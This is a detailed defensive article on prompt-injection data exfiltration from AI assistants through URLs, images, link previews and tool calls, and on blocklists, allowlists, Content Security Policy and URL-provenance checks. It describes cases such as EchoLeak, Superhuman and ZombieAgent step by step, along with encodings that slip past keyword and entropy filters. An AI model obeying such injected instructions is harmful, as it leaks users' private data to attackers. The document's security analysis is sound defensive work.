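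Security companies add some of these pages to their filters. Unit 42 published 16 addresses and Zscaler published 11, with one site on both lists. The samples are too small and selective to measure overlap, but they illustrate the problem of defining what belongs on a blocklist. Unit 42's list includes an article about accessibility settings that contains a hidden instruction for models to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A company might want to remove that instruction, but it would gain little from blocking the article.

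Nobody seems to have published a study that checks a large sample of injected pages against existing blocklists. Researchers would need to record each list's result before reporting the pages, and count page entries separately from domain entries. Until then, a clean result is evidence about phishing and malware, but provides almost no evidence about whether a page contains instructions for a model.

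### Links that models invent

Models sometimes produce wrong addresses without any attack. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which researchers asked a model where to log in to the services of 50 brands. The model gave 131 host names, and the brands did not control 34% of them. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has had several successors, so the rate may now be lower.

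An attacker can register a domain name that a model has invented and wait for the model to send people there. Unit 42 ran 685,339 queries about 913 brands on two models and collected 2.1 million URLs. It confirmed 13,229 as malicious, about 0.6%. Roughly 250,000 of the invented domains were still unregistered. Unit 42 also predicted some registrations 18 to 51 days before attackers made them, which suggests that a defender could find and register the most likely names first.

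Models also repeat malicious addresses that already exist. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that four models all produced the same 2,029 malicious domains but only 1,119 identical malicious URLs. A list of domains will therefore catch more of the links that a model writes from memory than a list of complete URLs will.

Software can check a link in the model's answer in three ways before displaying it.

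A DNS or registry lookup finds unregistered domains but not parked ones, which have an owner and often a working page. The software should look up only the registrable domain, because a hostile instruction could make the model put private data in a subdomain, and looking up the full host name would then send that data to the attacker's DNS server.

A link that a model writes is suspicious if its domain was registered after the model's training data was collected, because the model can't have learned a genuine address from that data if the domain didn't exist yet. The exception is a link that came from an email or page the assistant had just read. Checking the registration date also catches expired domains that an attacker has registered again, because they normally get a new date.

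Registration data seldom shows who controls a domain, since most owners' names are hidden. A table of official domains works better. Zscaler tested models on a fake site for DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. The fake site's domain combined the brand's name with the ending .auction. Without the official site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. No model accepted it when Zscaler included the official site. Ordinary software could check a domain against the table without a model, and for login pages it could insert the address from the table.

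These checks are not enough on hosts with many users. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports that models invent GitHub accounts as well as domains, and that an attacker can register either. The domain in such a link is real, old and respected, so the software should check whether the account exists and how old it is before an agent downloads anything. In the tests in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), no coding assistant refused to run code from a hostile repository on the basis of the code's contents.

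### Removing suspicious links from Gemini's answers

Google applies Safe Browsing to the answers of its Gemini assistant. If a user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains an unsafe URL, Gemini replaces the URL with "suspicious link removed". Google described this in June 2025 as one of several layers of protection, but did not say how many harmful links the check catches or how many harmless ones it removes.

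The redaction protects a person who might click the link in the summary. It can't undo the effect of a page that the model has already read, and it would not remove a false account number or a link to an attacker's page on a clean host. Its effectiveness also depends on how quickly Safe Browsing lists new threats. Mistaken redactions do little harm, though. If Gemini removes the supplier's genuine link, the office manager still has the summary and can find the link in the original email.

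## Restricting where a model's output can send data

A pipeline can restrict an assistant's requests to approved domains, which also blocks requests to malicious domains that nobody has reported yet and a blocklist would miss. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and argues in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* that the only reliable way to prevent these attacks is to remove one of the three. The way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove, Willison argues. An assistant that summarises email has to read both private data and strangers' text, but it seldom needs to contact an unapproved server.

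### Four ways that output causes a request

Suppose the hidden sentence on the invoice page has made the model write a URL that contains inbox text. The data leaves only when a program requests that URL, which can happen in four ways.

| Route | What sends the request | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The assistant's server | Network allowlist |
| Image in the reply | The user's browser or app | Removal of external images; Content Security Policy |
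| Link preview | The chat company's server | Previews turned off |
| Click on a link | The user's browser | Removal of links, or a confirmation page |

Each route needs its own restriction because different computers send the requests. A rule in the office manager's browser has no effect on a page that the assistant's server fetches. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a leak of this kind from Google's assistant. Gemini's defences against leaks through images did not apply to its browsing tool, which sent a user's saved details and location to an attacker's address without asking for confirmation.

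Tools can also leak data without an unusual URL. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories, which anyone can read. If an attacker can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool, that reveals one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Network allowlists for tool calls

A network allowlist blocks connections to any host not on the list. The company can enforce it in the tool that fetches pages or at a proxy that carries all the assistant's traffic. The proxy is safer for an agent with several tools. In one attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, a rule stopped the file-reading tools from opening a protected file, but the model read it with a terminal command instead. An agent could similarly bypass an allowlist in the page-fetching tool if it could also run programs that connect to the internet.

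HTTPS encrypts a request's path and query, so the proxy can normally read only the host. It can allow or refuse docs.example, but it can't allow just one folder there. The fetching tool has the complete URL, so it can complement the proxy's check with narrower rules.

The software should check the list before it looks up the host in DNS, since the lookup alone can leak data that the model has put in a subdomain.

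An email tool needs a separate list of permitted recipients, because a network rule that lets the assistant reach the company's mail server also lets it write to anyone. The office assistant could email colleagues freely but ask the office manager before writing to a new outside address.

### Removing images and setting a Content Security Policy

Chatbots usually write their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window converts to HTML. In Markdown, `![Chart](https://images.example/chart.png)` displays a picture, and the browser requests it without a click. Software can prevent the request by removing images with external addresses, as Gemini does. It should do this after parsing the Markdown, because the same image can be written in several ways and a search for one will miss the others.

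A Content Security Policy (CSP) provides a second barrier. The server that delivers the chat page sends a header with a list of permitted sources, and the browser refuses to load anything else. For example:

`Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://images.office.example`

This header permits images from the page's own server and one other host, so the browser never sends a request for an image on attacker.example. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft W3C web standard, allows an entry such as `*.office.example` to permit every subdomain at any depth. An entry can also name a path, but since Level 2, the standard has required browsers to ignore the path when they reach the image through a redirect. An attacker can therefore use an open redirect on a permitted host to get around a path restriction.

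A strict policy may break pages that legitimately load images from elsewhere. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, recommends starting in report-only mode, in which the browser loads everything but reports what the policy would have blocked.

W3C describes CSP as "not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content. A list of permitted image sources does not stop the user from following a link, because CSP allows navigation unless a policy specifically restricts it. The policy also protects only people who read the reply in a program that enforces it. A terminal, code editor or ticketing system that receives the same text may load the address automatically.

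A reply can also be displayed later somewhere with weaker protections. In May 2026, Willison described a leak of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening the message loaded external images whose URLs contained data. That data could include links for downloading files from the user's OneDrive without a login, so a short URL could expose a whole document.

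### Turning off previews and confirming clicks

*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that the agent OpenClaw was vulnerable by default to data leaks through link previews when people used it through Telegram. A setting in OpenClaw's configuration file turns the previews off. Developers have to check each combination of agent and chat program, because the chat program makes the request for the preview and different programs offer different options. PromptArmor would like chat companies to let people turn previews off in individual channels and keep them elsewhere.

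Clicks are harder to restrict because people want working links. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant collected information from the inbox and put it in a link as invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, and clicking it sent the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon stopped a similar leak in its Q assistant by not rendering links.

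Google has kept links in Gemini. According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Google closed a report about data leaks through clicked links in October 2025, marking it infeasible to fix. Gemini's Safe Browsing check does not stop such a leak if the attacker uses a new domain.

A confirmation page is a compromise between removing links and leaving them alone. In Google's Colab notebooks, Embrace The Red reports, clicking a link first opens a page where the user must confirm the destination. Such a page is most useful if it shows the real host and the decoded query, so that users can see their own emails in the address, although they still won't recognise data that the model encoded before putting it in the link.

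A system can also require users to confirm tool calls. PromptArmor recommends a setting in Notion AI, a writing assistant, that requires confirmation for web requests. Microsoft's Outlook assistant drafts emails, but the user has to approve and send them. Confirmation works well for familiar actions such as sending a message. Lan and colleagues argue that requiring approval for every network request would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that users usually can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is genuine.

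### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs made it leak this material with a single email. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, only to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message. The attack got past several defences:

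1. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's classifiers for prompt injection let it through.
2. Copilot removed ordinary Markdown links and images with outside addresses. It did not recognise the reference style, in which the address appears on a separate line, so an image with private data in its URL reached the chat window.
3. The page's CSP blocked images from the attacker's server but permitted `*.teams.microsoft.com`. One Teams service fetched any outside address that a visitor put in its query. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and the Teams server passed the data to the attacker.

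To make retrieval more likely, the researchers repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff holidays and onboarding. They also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot cited. A first version of the last step used SharePoint instead of Teams, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

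*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attack on customers. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) notes that by 12 June 2025 other analysts had also found no sign of real attacks.

The image list that Ravia published also contained `*.bing.com`, and a year later data leaked through that entry too. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, and Copilot took the text in the link's query as an instruction. Its reply contained an image with a bing.com address. Bing's image search fetches a picture from an address it is given, so Bing's server sent the attacker's server a request with the title of one of the victim's emails in the path.

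Microsoft's software neutralised HTML in Copilot's replies, but only once the reply was complete. The browser displayed the text as it arrived, so it had requested the image before the software began cleaning the reply. Software therefore has to clean each part of a reply before displaying it, or wait for the whole reply and clean it before displaying any of it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw as well.

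### Superhuman AI

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on Superhuman Mail, an email program with an AI assistant. The attack began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. One unopened message contained an instruction to offer the user a feedback form, along with the address of a Google Form that belonged to the attacker. This text was in white type on a white background, though PromptArmor notes that plain text would have worked too.

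Superhuman's CSP blocked images from unknown hosts but allowed docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. A form's owner can create a link that fills in and submits an answer as soon as a program requests the link. The attacker's instruction made the assistant put the emails into the answer field of such a link and present the link as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, Google stored the emails as a response to the attacker's form.

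Image requests use GET, the web's method for retrieving data, and developers often assume that a GET request changes nothing on the server. Here, the request created a record that the attacker could read later. The attacker did not need a server or access to Google's logs. In one test, a single reply leaked the full text of several sensitive emails, and in another, a single reply leaked parts of more than 40.

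PromptArmor also found that the assistant's web search could open any URL, so an attacker could have sent the data directly to their own domain. Fixing the image policy alone would not have prevented this. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on 8 December 2025, the first working day after the report, and PromptArmor published the case on 12 January 2026.

A few months later, the same kind of form worked against OpenAI's Codex, an agent that had recently gained plugins for email and other everyday work. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, when a user asked Codex to sort their inbox, an attacker could obtain the full contents of the emails it reviewed. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026 and published it in May, and OpenAI has fixed it.

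### Why an allowed domain can still leak data

An allowlist restricts which hosts can receive a request, but a permitted host may store or forward data for people the company doesn't know. The table lists six permitted hosts or groups of hosts through which researchers got data out. Willison's notes describe the Claude Cowork, Antigravity and Salesforce cases.

| Permitted host | Product | How the data could reach an attacker |
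|---|---|---|
| docs.google.com | Superhuman Mail | A form stored it |
| api.anthropic.com | Claude Cowork | The agent uploaded files using the attacker's own access key |
| webhook.site | Antigravity | The site records requests for whoever created the address |
| `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` | Salesforce Agentforce | The domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| `*.teams.microsoft.com` | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A service forwarded the request |
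| `*.bing.com` | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Image search forwarded the request |

The entry for webhook.site was a clear mistake, since the site exists to collect requests. The entry for api.anthropic.com is harder to avoid because Cowork presumably needs Anthropic's servers. A rule for that host could allow only requests that use the customer's own access key, but a firewall that checks only the host name can't apply this rule, because doing so requires reading the request.

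Before adding a host, a company can ask:

- Can a stranger open an account, form or page there and read what visitors send?
- Does any service on the host fetch or redirect to an address that a visitor supplies?
- Does the organisation that the company trusts still own the domain?

Nobody outside Google or Microsoft can answer the first two questions with confidence for every service under google.com or bing.com. A host that serves only the company's own image files is much easier to assess. Wildcards make the review harder because they also admit services that don't exist yet. The company should repeat the review periodically because allowed domains can expire, as one of Salesforce's did. After that leak, Salesforce corrected its policy and added a list of trusted URLs for the links its agent produces.

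### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, Lan and colleagues tested restrictions on requests as well as warnings to the model. Their main experiment used the same small Qwen2.5-7B agent. They put the attack in one of four parts of a page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the model to send a secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

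The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless, so a check of the reply alone would have missed about 400 leaks. The requests were easy to see in the network log.

Lan and colleagues then ran defences against the simplest attack, in which the instruction is in the page body and the secret is sent in one request. They tested each defence 30 times, and the table includes the warnings and tags for comparison.

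| Defence | Runs with a recorded attempt | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The result for the allowlist is sound but narrow. In every run, the model tried to send the secret and the software blocked it. But Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain, evil-collector.net, that was clearly outside the list. The list contained three hosts of an imaginary company and example.com, and no run tested whether any of these could store or forward data. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can use compromised legitimate domains or open redirects.

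The experiment also doesn't measure how much the allowlist reduces an agent's usefulness. The agent only had to summarise a page that the software had already fetched, so blocking all further requests didn't interfere with its task. An assistant that researches suppliers on the open web would be much less useful under the same list.

The "redirect detection" filter blocked URLs with numeric IP addresses, certain domain endings such as .xyz, or any of five words in the path, including "collect". It did not follow redirects, so the test does not support the abstract's claim that analyzing redirect chains is effective. The paper's sample attack URL has the path `/collect`. If the tested attack used the same path, the filter blocked it because of a word that any attacker could change.

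Zero leaks in 30 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. The highest leak rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A defence that let through nearly one attack in ten could therefore also have produced zero leaks. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a leak. This calculation matters more for filters whose result depends on how the model words its request than for the allowlist, which gives the same answer for the same host every time. A single run with a form on a permitted host could reveal a leak that thousands more runs with evil-collector.net would miss.

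### Keyword and entropy filters

Content filters test what a request contains instead of where it goes. The keyword filter in *Silent Egress* blocked any URL containing a string such as "api_key", "secret", "password", "token" or "auth". It catches URLs into which a model has copied a labelled password. It would also block a newspaper's `/author/` pages, because "author" contains "auth", and many genuine password-reset links.

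Most private data contains none of these words. "The merger closes on Friday" would pass, as would a salary or a medical result. Encoding also hides the words. In base64, "secret" becomes `c2VjcmV0`. Willison describes an attack by Zenity Labs on the coding tool Cursor that avoided suspicious words. To get an access token, Zenity told the agent to find a "rotten apple", defined as a long string with a certain beginning, and to send it in a parameter named "apple".

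Entropy filters look for random-looking text, because passwords and access keys are often random. If pᵢ is the share of the characters in a string that are character i, the Shannon entropy in bits per character is

H = −(the sum of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ over all the different characters).

A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. For a given length, entropy is highest when every character is different, and it then equals log₂ of the length. It also cannot exceed log₂ of the number of different characters in the string.

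Lan and colleagues blocked values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4 bits. Since log₂ 16 = 4, a value must contain more than 16 different characters to exceed that threshold. The rule therefore can't block any value of 16 characters or fewer, or hexadecimal text of any length, which uses only 16 different characters. An attacker can defeat the filter by telling the model to convert the data to hexadecimal first.

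| Value in the URL | Length | Entropy | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, the paper's sample key | 20 | 3.85 | No |
| The same key in hexadecimal | 40 | At most 4 | No |
| A 16-digit card number | 16 | At most 3.32 | No |
| `quarterly+budget+for+the+new+office+in+Birmingham` | 49 | 4.11 | Yes |

The rule blocks a harmless search and passes the sample key. It would catch many long random keys if the model sent them whole and unchanged. Raising the threshold would let more harmless searches through, but it would raise the minimum length of a secret that the rule can catch. At a threshold of 4.5 bits, the rule can only catch strings with at least 23 different characters.

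These limits make the zeros for the two content filters hard to explain. Both filters act after the model has written a request, and Lan and colleagues do not report telling the model about them. Yet recorded attempts fell from 100% to 23% with the keyword filter and to none with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret, and that it avoided high-entropy values when the entropy filter was active. Encoding would explain why the keyword filter did not react, but the encoded requests should then have reached the attacker's server, and none did. A model that doesn't know about a filter also has no reason to avoid it. The published description does not rule out other differences between the runs, so these two rows are not good evidence that the filters work.

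A company can avoid most false alarms from content filters by having them search for the exact secrets its assistant can see and their common encodings. This requires a list of what is secret, which is practical for access keys but not for everything in an inbox.

### Splitting a secret across several requests

A filter that examines one request at a time cannot detect data split into small enough pieces. The sample key splits into `SECRE`, `T_API`, `_KEY_` and `12345`. None of these contains a forbidden word, and all are too short for the entropy rule. Each looks like a product code or a page number. The attacker's server receives the pieces in four separate requests and joins them.

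Splitting makes the attack less reliable because the model has to keep count and call the tool several times. In Lan and colleagues' main experiment, the agent contacted the attacker in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to split the secret. The second figure counts any contact, so the attacker may have received the complete secret in fewer than 185 runs.

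Lan and colleagues also report that splitting reduced the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request from 97% to 26%. That figure may be wrong, because they report only 16% for the first three requests together. By their own definition, a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three, so the share for the first three cannot be lower.

Pieces can be smaller still. The attacker can set up one address for each letter and have the model visit them in order, so that no URL contains any private text. If the model makes r requests and each goes to one of m addresses, the sequence can carry up to

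r × log₂ m bits.

A six-digit login code holds about 20 bits, so five visits to addresses from a set of 26, one for each letter, are enough to leak it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that this can happen even if software approves every full URL. The attacker may miss a repeated request because the browser answers it from a stored copy, and requests can arrive out of order. The post suggests refusing to open the same full URL twice in a session, which would also make repeated letters harder to send.

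To detect a secret split across several requests, software has to keep a record of earlier ones. It can join all the values sent to one host during a session and test the combined text. It can also limit the number of requests, for example by stopping the assistant after five requests to a host that the office has never used. An attacker can respond by spreading the pieces over several hosts or days, and the limit will also interrupt legitimate work, such as reading a long manual page by page. According to the article on trackr.live, these measures are worth the drawbacks only for companies that expect a patient attacker. A host allowlist blocks a split secret as easily as a whole one, provided that none of the pieces can leave through a permitted host.

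## Checking where an exact URL came from

Exact-URL provenance checks whether a complete URL existed in a source that could not have put the user's private data into it. If a link was already on the public web last week, the model cannot have added text from today's emails to it. The software therefore doesn't have to judge whether the host is trustworthy or whether the query string looks like a password.

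A domain allowlist, by contrast, accepts any address on a permitted host, including one the model has just composed. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which Google's coding tool could send out a user's credentials and code because its allowlist included webhook.site. An exact-URL check would have blocked the request, since no earlier source had an address containing those credentials.

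The table compares the two checks for a company that has put docs.example on its allowlist.

| Address | Domain allowlist | Exact-URL check against a public index |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example/guide`, a public page | Allows it | Allows it |
| `https://docs.example/form?answer=merger+closes+friday` | Allows it | Refuses it |
| `https://cafe.example/menu`, a public page | Refuses it | Allows it |
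| `https://docs.example/d/8fk2q`, a colleague's private file | Allows it | Refuses it |

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI described its version of the check in January 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A crawler explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or image automatically, software looks up the complete URL in the crawler's records.
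3. If the URL matches a recorded one, the agent loads it.
4. If it doesn't, the software tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning.

The user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. The warning shows the address, and the user can copy the link or open it anyway. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, believes that once a user has typed an address, ChatGPT also treats it as safe for the rest of the session.

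The protection depends on how strictly the software defines a match. If it ignored the query string, an attacker could put data there. If it ignored case, a path with 20 letters could carry 20 bits, one per letter. Some tolerance is still useful, because two spellings of a URL often lead to the same page. The software can safely accept a variant spelling if it requests the recorded URL rather than the one the model wrote.

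A public URL can itself contain secrets. *The Silent Spill* (2026) measures leaks of sensitive data in public collections of URLs. Opening such a URL might open a stranger's private file or use up a one-time link, though it doesn't reveal anything from the office manager's inbox.

### How the check developed

Rehberger reported the leak through images to OpenAI in early 2023. He also reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a Content Security Policy. OpenAI took its first measure in December 2023, when the ChatGPT web page began calling a function named `url_safe` to check each image's address before displaying the image. Willison (2023) considered the fix half-baked. The iOS app did not have it yet, and he expected attackers to get data past the check by putting it in subdomains or file names.

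Outsiders could not tell which addresses the function classified as safe. Rehberger suspected that it checked Microsoft's Bing index, and he presented ways to bypass the function at Black Hat Europe 2024. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) described an attack that sent personal data one character per URL. The paper predicted a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses that users pasted in.

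OpenAI strengthened the function around August 2025. It had fixed ShadowLeak by banning ChatGPT from adding data to URLs, but Radware got around the ban with an attack called ZombieAgent. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ZombieAgent used addresses that each ended in a different letter or digit, such as example.com/a and example.com/b. ChatGPT could leak private data by opening the addresses in the order that spelled it out. OpenAI then restricted links from emails, except links in a well-known public index.

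OpenAI explained the index in a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but he doesn't consider the problem solved. In the paper, OpenAI acknowledges one of the remaining leaks, which uses a separate address for each letter.

### Google's record of where each address appeared

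Google's *Mitigating URL-based Exfiltration in Gemini* describes software that checks URLs in Gemini's output against the conversation's sources. The software records URLs from sources that cannot alter them, including the user's prompts, search results and mail. It blocks any output URL that appears only in sources that could have altered it, such as the model's own text or the results of code execution.

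Mail qualifies as a source of links even though a stranger may have written it. An attacker who sends an email doesn't know what the assistant will read later, so the link can't contain that information. Code execution doesn't qualify because a program could add a secret to an address and return the result as if it were an existing link.

An inbox is a suitable source only if the model can't write to it. An assistant that can email the user's own inbox, as Copilot Cowork could, might put private data in a URL, send it to the user and read the message back, which would put the URL on the approved list. Shared documents, calendar entries and saved notes create the same problem. To prevent this, the software has to record who wrote each item and treat anything the assistant wrote as model output.

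Google makes exceptions for corrected addresses and well-known ones. Otherwise the rule would block links in which the model had fixed a small error, as well as the front pages of famous sites that it knew from training. A well-known front page is a fairly safe exception because the attacker can't read that site's logs. Corrections are riskier. If a rule accepted any single changed character in a 20-character path of lower-case letters and digits, each position would have 35 alternatives, for 700 variants in total, and the choice among them could carry about 9.5 bits per request.

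In Chrome, Google also uses a deterministic check that restricts the URLs the agent's model generates to known, public ones.

### Anthropic's web fetch tool

Anthropic sells developers a tool that lets its Claude models open web pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for it, describes a rule that also depends on the conversation. In the version from June 2026, Claude could fetch a URL only if it had already appeared in one of these places:

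- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs
- the result of an earlier web search or fetch

Claude could not fetch an address it had composed itself or one that came from Anthropic's code-execution tools. The fetch tool also rejected URLs longer than 250 characters. Developers could restrict it to certain domains and cap the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default. Anthropic warned that some risk remained and advised against using the tool where Claude reads untrusted text alongside sensitive data.

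When the tool came out, Willison (2025) had hoped it would open only addresses from the user's own prompts, and was disappointed that the rule was looser. Willison (2026) later described how Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links on fetched pages to extract a user's personal data. Paul built a site where he claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by browsing profiles letter by letter. Each page contained links for the next letter, so Claude never had to compose an address. The site received the user's name, home city and employer, which were in Claude's memory of earlier chats.

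Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This makes the tool less useful, because an assistant that opens a supplier's front page can no longer follow a link there to the price list. It has to find the list through a search or get the address from the user.

The permission for developers' own tools also needs care, because a tool that saves notes and reads them back could return an address that Claude itself wrote as a tool result. The documentation makes no exception for this case, so developers should test for it.

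### How much the choice of address can reveal

All three methods make it harder for the model to write data into an address, but the model can still leak data through its choice of which approved addresses to open. Rehberger points out that anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has 36 pages in OpenAI's index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit.

As with a secret split across several requests, each visit to one of N approved addresses carries at most log₂ N bits. The minimum number of requests is therefore

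requests = (bits in the secret) / log₂ N, rounded up.

A random 16-digit number contains 16 × log₂ 10, or about 53.2, bits. A request to one of 36 addresses carries at most 5.2 bits, so sending the number takes at least 11 requests. With 4,096 addresses, a request carries up to 12 bits, and five requests are enough.

Reaching these minimums requires an efficient encoding. A model that opened one page per digit would need 16 requests. If each of 1,000 pages stood for a different three-digit group, it would need six.

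Many secrets are much smaller than a 16-digit number. Identifying one of 1,000 employees takes about 10 bits, which a model can send in two requests if it can choose from 36 addresses each time. The answer to "Is the company about to be sold?" takes one bit. The model can send that with a single approved address, by opening the page if the answer is yes and doing nothing if it is no.

A public index limits N differently from a record of the conversation, because it accepts any recorded address, even one the model composed and never saw written down. An attacker whose site had a million numbered pages in the index could describe the numbering in one sentence, and the model could then leak a six-digit login code with a single request for the page with that number. A crawler might not record a million nearly identical pages, and the index's operator can limit how many it accepts from one site.

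Under a conversation rule, the model must have received each address in full. At roughly 20 tokens per address, a list of 4,096 would be about 80,000 tokens long, which software could easily notice in an email. Paul's site avoided such a long list by supplying a few links at a time. An index would make his method harder, because the crawler would need to have recorded a page for every possible sequence of letters. Eight-letter names alone would require about 209 billion pages.

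### Caching, repeat visits and request limits

Rehberger proposes banning repeat visits to the same page, so a model that tried to spell out "anna" by visiting one page per letter would reveal only "an". His alternative, caching pages for a few minutes, has the same effect.

These measures prevent simple spelling but not efficient coding. If the model opens 11 different pages out of 36, there are 36 × 35 × … × 26 possible sequences, which can carry about 54.4 bits, still enough for the 16-digit number. Opening all 36 pages once over a whole session can carry at most about 138 bits, or 41 random digits.

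Losing the order of the requests hurts the attacker more. If pages load in parallel and arrive in an unpredictable order, the attacker can learn from the log only which pages the model opened. Each of the 36 pages was either opened or not, so the set carries at most 36 bits.

The table shows the fewest requests that could carry a random 16-digit number in one session under different restrictions.

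| Restriction | 36 addresses | 4,096 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 5 |
| No repeat visits | 11 | 5 |
| No repeat visits, and the order is lost | Impossible | 6 |
| At most 10 requests | Impossible (51.7 bits) | 5 |
| At most 3 requests | Impossible (15.5 bits) | Impossible (36 bits) |

An attacker can also design addresses that work despite caching and out-of-order requests. With 160 pages, ten for each position in the number, the model could open one page per position without repeating a visit, and each address would show where its digit belongs. Paul's nested links also produced a new address at every step, so a ban on repeat visits would not have stopped them.

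*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tests how AI services store and reuse pages, including whether they treat different URLs as the same page. If a cache treats two URLs as different pages, the attacker can use both for the same letter. Anthropic's tool caches pages, but Anthropic warns that this behaviour may change, so developers should not rely on it for security.

A limit on the number of requests is the most predictable of these measures because it applies however the attacker encodes the data. The limit needs to cover a long enough period, however. ChatGPT opened at most 10 URLs per prompt, so the 2024 attack on it could send only 10 characters per prompt, but every new prompt allowed another 10.

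### False alarms on new, personal and signed links

The supplier's invoice is at `https://billing.supplier.example/invoices/october?id=4821`. No public page links to it, so OpenAI's crawler should never have recorded it, and the index check would flag a perfectly genuine link. Three kinds of harmless address cause most of this trouble:

- New pages, such as a news report published ten minutes ago, may not be in the index yet.
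- Personal links, such as invoices, parcel tracking and shared files, should never be in it.
- Signed links, which many storage services use, contain a long code that grants access for a limited time. Many are also longer than the 250 characters that Anthropic's tool accepted.

Telling the agent to try another website works for a news story, which several outlets will cover. An invoice exists at only one address, so the software has to ask the office manager. If her agent opens 1,000 emailed links a month and 400 of them are personal, she will see about 20 warnings every working day, nearly all of them false, and will probably learn to click through them.

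Google's method would accept the invoice link because it came from an email. This is reasonable because the supplier wrote the link and already knows the invoice number. But a rule that accepts every link in an email would also accept ZombieAgent's set of letter addresses. A company could allow the assistant to open one or two links per message without asking, which is enough for an invoice. If the message contained 36 links, one request could still leak about 5 bits, and two could leak about 10.

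Warnings can also help if they show the user what information the request would transmit, as OpenAI's do in some cases. This is easier to judge than a long address, and the user could recognise a sentence from her own inbox. The warning would not reveal a secret conveyed by the choice of a page called `/k`, because the address would contain nothing private.

Some users may accept more interruptions in return for better protection. OpenAI offers them Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests that could transfer sensitive data (Willison, 2026). By mid-2026, OpenAI was making it available to personal accounts, including free ones.

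### Products where the check was missing

A URL check protects only the parts of a product that call it. When OpenAI introduced `url_safe` for images on its website, Rehberger found that the iOS and macOS apps did not use it. An image check also could not stop Radware's ShadowLeak attack, because Deep Research sent the requests itself. Tenable found a similar gap in Gemini's browsing tool.

Rehberger lists such gaps as a remaining risk, because a developer who adds a feature may not know that the check exists. By March 2026, OpenAI had applied the check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Searches need separate treatment because a useful query is often a new combination of words that no index contains. The apps that ChatGPT can build and run instead use an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication and asks for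 consent.

### Hostile pages at approved addresses

A crawler's record of a URL shows only that the address was public, so an approved URL may still lead to a page with hostile instructions. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking data through the URL itself, and does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

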